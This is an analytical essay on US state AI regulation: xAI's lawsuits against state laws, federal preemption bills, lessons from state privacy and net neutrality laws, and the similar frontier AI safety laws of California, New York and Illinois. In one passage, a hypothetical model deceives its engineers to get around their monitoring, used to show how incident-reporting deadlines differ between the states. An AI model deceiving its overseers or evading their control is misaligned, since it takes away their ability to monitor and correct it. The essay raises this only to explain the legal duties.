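Challengers to state AI laws have relied mainly on parts of the Constitution other than the commerce clause. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued at least three states over such laws, and only its Colorado suit is known to include a commerce clause claim.

xAI's California suit, from December 2025, concerns AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The company appealed.

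In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over its law against algorithmic discrimination. It argued that the law regulated companies outside the state and burdened interstate commerce, and added claims about free speech, vagueness and equal protection. Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case, objecting that the law would push companies to discriminate by race and sex, in breach of the equal protection clause (Justice Department, 2026). Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) point out in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's complaint did not mention effects on other states. The omission is striking because an executive order had told the department to use the commerce clause. Colorado had repealed the law by July, so the case is unlikely to produce a ruling on the interstate commerce claim.

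The third suit has gone better for xAI. Minnesota's nudification ban took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI argues that the ban violates the First Amendment. In a statement filed in the case, the Justice Department said that the ban went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). On 2 October a federal appeals court put the ban on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

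The Minnesota order is a setback for that state, but it does little to support a single national rule, because the First Amendment also binds Congress. If the amendment prevents Minnesota from banning these tools, it would probably prevent Congress from passing the same ban. Equal protection works in much the same way, since courts apply it to the federal government through the Fifth Amendment. For SB 53, the appeal over AB 2013 is the most relevant one, because both laws require developers to publish information about their models.

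### Federal bills with rules of their own

Courts seem unlikely to use the commerce clause to bar states from regulating frontier models, so the decision is left to Congress. Congress can preempt state AI laws, or it can expressly permit laws that the dormant commerce clause would otherwise forbid.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that combined preemption with federal duties. Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. For three years, states could not pass or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). This would probably block SB 53. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the leading developers would face audits twice a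 year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

This draft was a more serious offer than the 2025 moratorium because it was shorter and narrower, and it put something in place of the state laws it displaced. But Congress was slow to act on AI bills that year. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

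By December the leading proposals had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast developers increase their models' capabilities. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

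The backstop argument holds until strong federal rules take effect, so their effective date matters. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage, but stronger state laws could cover the gap because the bill leaves them in place. A ceiling that displaced state laws at signing but imposed federal duties only later would work like a short moratorium.

The case for state freedom then depends on the experimenter argument, which counts mainly against a ceiling. Suppose Congress requires two audits a year, a number it has guessed at. A floor would let New York require four, so everyone could see whether the extra audits caught anything, while a ceiling would prevent that experiment. But a floor only allows experiments with stricter rules, so no state could test whether one audit a year would be enough.

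A federal floor also does not answer the spillover objection, because when New York requires a developer to undergo four audits, the effects reach the whole country. How much this matters depends on the rule. An extra audit or a faster incident report places little burden on people in other states, and they also learn whatever it reveals. A state rule that kept a useful model off the market would harm them a great deal. Congress could therefore set a floor for disclosure, audits and incident reports, and a ceiling for rules on how companies train and release models. California would lose some power, but states could still run the experiments that least burden people elsewhere.

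## What privacy law, net neutrality and the first AI laws show

Wiener cites California's privacy and net neutrality laws as signs that the state can step in when Congress doesn't. Both laws are old enough to offer some evidence on the disputed questions of whether state AI laws fill a gap and push Congress to act, and whether states end up with similar or conflicting rules.

### Privacy laws and Congress

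The United States has federal privacy laws for particular fields, such as health care and banking, but no general one. California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in June 2018. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had collected enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the November ballot. Legislators find it much harder to amend a law that voters have passed than an ordinary one. Mactaggart offered to withdraw his measure if the legislature passed a privacy bill by 28 June, and it passed one unanimously that day, about a week after the bill's text appeared. The CCPA lets Californians see the personal information that a business holds about them, have it deleted and stop the business from selling it.

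Members of Congress have since written several privacy bills, but none has become law. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022. It would have replaced most state privacy laws, and Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, objected that it gave Californians less protection than they already had. The bill never reached the House floor. In 2024 a House committee canceled its vote on a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. Both bills set off arguments about preemption, as IAPP's *US State Privacy Laws Overview* (2025) notes, but members also disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue companies. My Privacy Blog's *20 State Privacy Laws 2026* (2026) mentions another bill before Congress, the SECURE Data Act, which would override the state laws.

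This history supports a warning from backers of the AI moratorium that states with their own laws will defend them against a national compromise. But Congress had also failed to pass a general privacy law in the decades before 2018, so the state laws may have added a reason for the deadlock without prolonging it.

In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to notify people of a data breach, and all 50 states now have one, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a letter in which state privacy authorities opposed the moratorium. Congress still has not passed a general breach law. This is good evidence that states can fill a gap in federal law, but it gives little reason to think that state laws spur Congress to act. The letter also cites federal health and banking privacy laws that allow stricter state rules, so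 Congress has set federal floors for privacy before.

### Net neutrality and the FCC

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking websites, slowing down a rival's video service or charging websites for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted net neutrality rules in 2015. To do so, it classified broadband as a "telecommunications service", a category over which federal law gives it broad powers.

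In December 2017, the FCC's new Republican majority reclassified broadband as an "information service", over which the agency has much less power, and repealed the rules. It also declared that states could not adopt such rules. In response, Wiener wrote SB 822, which banned blocking, slowing and paid priority in California and limited "zero-rating", the practice of not counting favored apps against a customer's data allowance. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill on 30 September 2018, and the Justice Department sued the same day.

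In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld most of the repeal but struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state rules. The judges reasoned that an agency cannot preempt state law in an area it has no power to regulate, and the FCC had just given up the power behind its 2015 rules. The Justice Department dropped its suit against California in early 2021, after a change of president, but broadband companies pursued their own. In January 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block SB 822 for much the same reason.

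The FCC voted to restore federal net neutrality rules in 2024, but the Sixth Circuit appeals court suspended them before they took effect. In January 2025 the court struck them down, holding that broadband is an information service under the federal statute, regardless of the FCC's position. California's SB 822 was not at issue in that case and stayed in force.

The rulings show only that an agency that gave up its power to regulate could not preempt the states. Congress could still override SB 822 at any time, because the Constitution gives it power over interstate commerce. The rulings are more useful for challenging preemption by the executive branch. Trump's December 2025 order told the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC would first have to show that Congress has given it power over AI models.

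SB 822 filled a gap. Californians have had net neutrality rules since March 2021, while the federal rules never came back into force. But SB 822 has not led Congress to pass a net neutrality law.

It is hard to tell what harm the law prevented, since providers rarely blocked websites before it either. But when SB 822 took effect, AT&T ended a programme that let companies pay to exempt their services from customers' data limits, both in California and in other states, on the grounds that the internet does not stop at state borders. A law on how companies build frontier models would probably affect other states even more, since broadband at least runs through cables and towers in known places.

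### Twenty-four privacy laws

By July 2026, 24 states had comprehensive privacy laws, according to Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws*. Some lists count 23 because they omit Florida, whose law has a revenue threshold of more than $1 billion. JD Supra's *A New Era of Comprehensive Privacy Laws* counts eight new laws in 2023, seven in 2024 and none in 2025. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont followed in 2026.

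California went first, but most other states copied Virginia's 2021 act instead. Clarip's *2026 U.S. Data Privacy Law Mid-Year Recap* (2026) notes that the newer laws closely resemble it. Virginia's act is easier on business than California's. It created no special privacy agency and does not let consumers sue, while Californians can sue over some data breaches. Republican-run states such as Texas and Tennessee chose Virginia's model, and so did Democratic-run states such as New Jersey and Minnesota. Privacy is therefore something of an exception to the party-line copying that DellaVigna and Kim found.

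States had two models for privacy law, and most picked Virginia's. This is weaker evidence for the laboratory argument than it looks, because Colorado, Utah and Connecticut passed similar laws before Virginia's took effect in January 2023 and so can't have been learning from its results. They may have liked the text, or found it easier to get past business lobbyists.

The state privacy authorities called the states' privacy laws "remarkably consistent" and credited deliberate cooperation, though they enforce these laws and were arguing against preemption. TeachPrivacy's *U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) also finds more similarities than differences. JD Supra cautions that rights that look identical can differ in detail. For example, one state's right of access may cover only information the consumer personally gave the company, while another's may cover more.

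The thresholds differ too. Rhode Island's law applies to a company that handles the data of 35,000 consumers, while Kentucky's generally starts at 100,000. A retailer with 50,000 customers in each state would have to follow Rhode Island's law but not Kentucky's, unless it made most of its money from selling data. Sorting this out is a nuisance and takes a lawyer, but the company can still follow both laws.

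Estimates of compliance costs are rough. Economists working for California's attorney general calculated in 2019 that businesses might spend up to $55 billion on initial compliance with the CCPA. They assumed a cost for each size of company, from $50,000 for one with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for one with more than 500, and multiplied it by the number of companies they expected the law to cover. They did not check this forecast against what companies later spent. The forecast also doesn't cover the added cost of a second or a twentieth similar law, which is the cost at issue in the patchwork argument.

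The absence of an exodus from California is weak evidence that its privacy law, the CCPA, cost companies little, because moving would not have exempted them. All the state privacy laws apply to companies elsewhere that do business in the state or collect its residents' data, as TeachPrivacy notes. In 2024 Wiener's office said that the technology industry had threatened to leave over the law but never did. Google, Apple and Meta stayed. Oracle moved its headquarters to Texas in 2020, but the CCPA would have been an odd reason to go.

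There is also no good comparison group for measuring the CCPA's effects. The EU's main privacy law took effect a month before California passed the CCPA, and many of the same companies were rebuilding their systems for Europe at the time, so the effects of the two laws are hard to separate.

### Three laws on frontier models

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same text. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. All three define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading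 its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only a few companies currently meet the thresholds, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
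| Report if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue offers a frontier model in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers discover that the model has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring. The deception occurred outside any test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so it counts as a critical safety incident under all three laws. Nobody is in imminent danger.

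The company must report to New York's Department of Financial Services and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Its report to California's Office of Emergency Services isn't due until 16 March. The three states require largely the same facts, so it makes sense to write one report and send it to all four offices by Thursday. A report on day ten would be on time in California but late in the other two states. If the company reported to nobody, it would risk penalties of up to $3 million for a first violation and up to $7 million, or 0.35% of its revenue, for a later one.

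New York and Illinois also require the company to file an ownership statement and help pay for enforcement, and Illinois will require it to hire an auditor starting in 2028. For a company of this size, this extra work looks small. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed the Illinois bill, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports.

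The laws are alike because New York amended its own to align with California's. An earlier version of New York's bill had fines starting at $10 million and rising to $30 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Governor Hochul thought the bill too vague, and she signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call New York's alignment with California a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", meaning that California's rule became the model for others.

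The copying was so rapid that New York had no results to learn from. Hochul struck her deal before SB 53 had taken effect. Illinois's legislators sent their bill to Governor JB Pritzker six months after SB 53 took effect, but there were still no official results. California's first yearly summary of safety incidents is not due until January 2027, New York's until 2028 and Illinois's until 2029. These summaries will be anonymous, and they may show how many incidents companies report but not how many the laws prevented. Democrats run all three states, so here the copying does fit the partisan pattern.

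Convergence also weakens the laboratory argument. As state laws become more alike, the patchwork shrinks, but comparing the laws reveals less. Illinois's audit requirement is the most useful remaining difference. Spillover will again leave no unaudited group for comparison, but the law requires companies to publish the auditors' reports, with redactions, so officials in California and New York can read them and judge whether the auditors found anything the companies had missed. New York may add third-party verification without waiting for those reports, since a state senator introduced a bill to do so, *S. 10373*, in May 2026.

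All three states are also prepared to defer partly to federal rules. Their laws let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard, if the state has designated that standard as at least roughly equivalent. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require audits. When Pritzker signed the Illinois bill in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Members of Congress proposed stronger AI bills later that year. The state laws may have helped, but AI models were also becoming much more capable, which would have worried Congress anyway.

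### Colorado's AI act

Colorado has had more trouble with the broad law it passed in May 2024 against discrimination by AI systems in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers of "high-risk" systems and the businesses using them would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination, and the businesses would also have had to carry out impact assessments. Governor Polis signed the bill with open misgivings and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes, and in August 2025 they postponed the law to the end of June 2026.

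Colorado repealed its AI Act in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, and its duties include meaningful human review. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the change as a refinement that shifts attention from the technology to its results.

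Business groups are still unhappy. In October, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply with the attorney general's draft rules and objected that the state had published no estimate of what they would cost (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). The attorney general's office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that the promise is not binding. Enforcement is also in some doubt. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that it is suspended because of xAI's suit against the earlier act, while Zweifel-Keegan, writing in late November, treats 1 January as a real deadline.

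Colorado's 2024 act was never tested, so other states had no evidence of whether it would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost. They still became more careful. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Texas legislators dropped most of the Colorado-style duties from theirs before passing it. Colorado's troubles may have deterred them, but so may the business lobbying that Colorado also faced.

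The act is better evidence of the drawbacks of experimenting. Companies faced two years of uncertainty and prepared for duties that never took effect. Some of them were outside Colorado, so the burden was not purely local. Still, I expect the same mistake would have been worse in a federal statute, because it would have covered every state and Congress is slow to fix its laws.

The state's new law also shows that state laws do not automatically converge. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day, and Zweifel-Keegan calls the two sets' thresholds "vastly different". A company that screens job applicants in both states must work out separately whether each set applies. These rules reach far more businesses than the frontier laws do.

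Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, conceded much of this in a letter to congressional leaders while Trump's executive order was still a draft (*Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*). He wrote that the 2024 act had "much room for improvement" and that state action risked creating a costly "patchwork quilt" of obligations. He still opposed a broad moratorium because it would leave people unprotected, and he argued for improving bad state laws instead. But he thought a robust federal law should preempt the states in most areas, as long as state attorneys general could enforce it. Under this backstop argument, Colorado would have no reason to resist a good federal ceiling.
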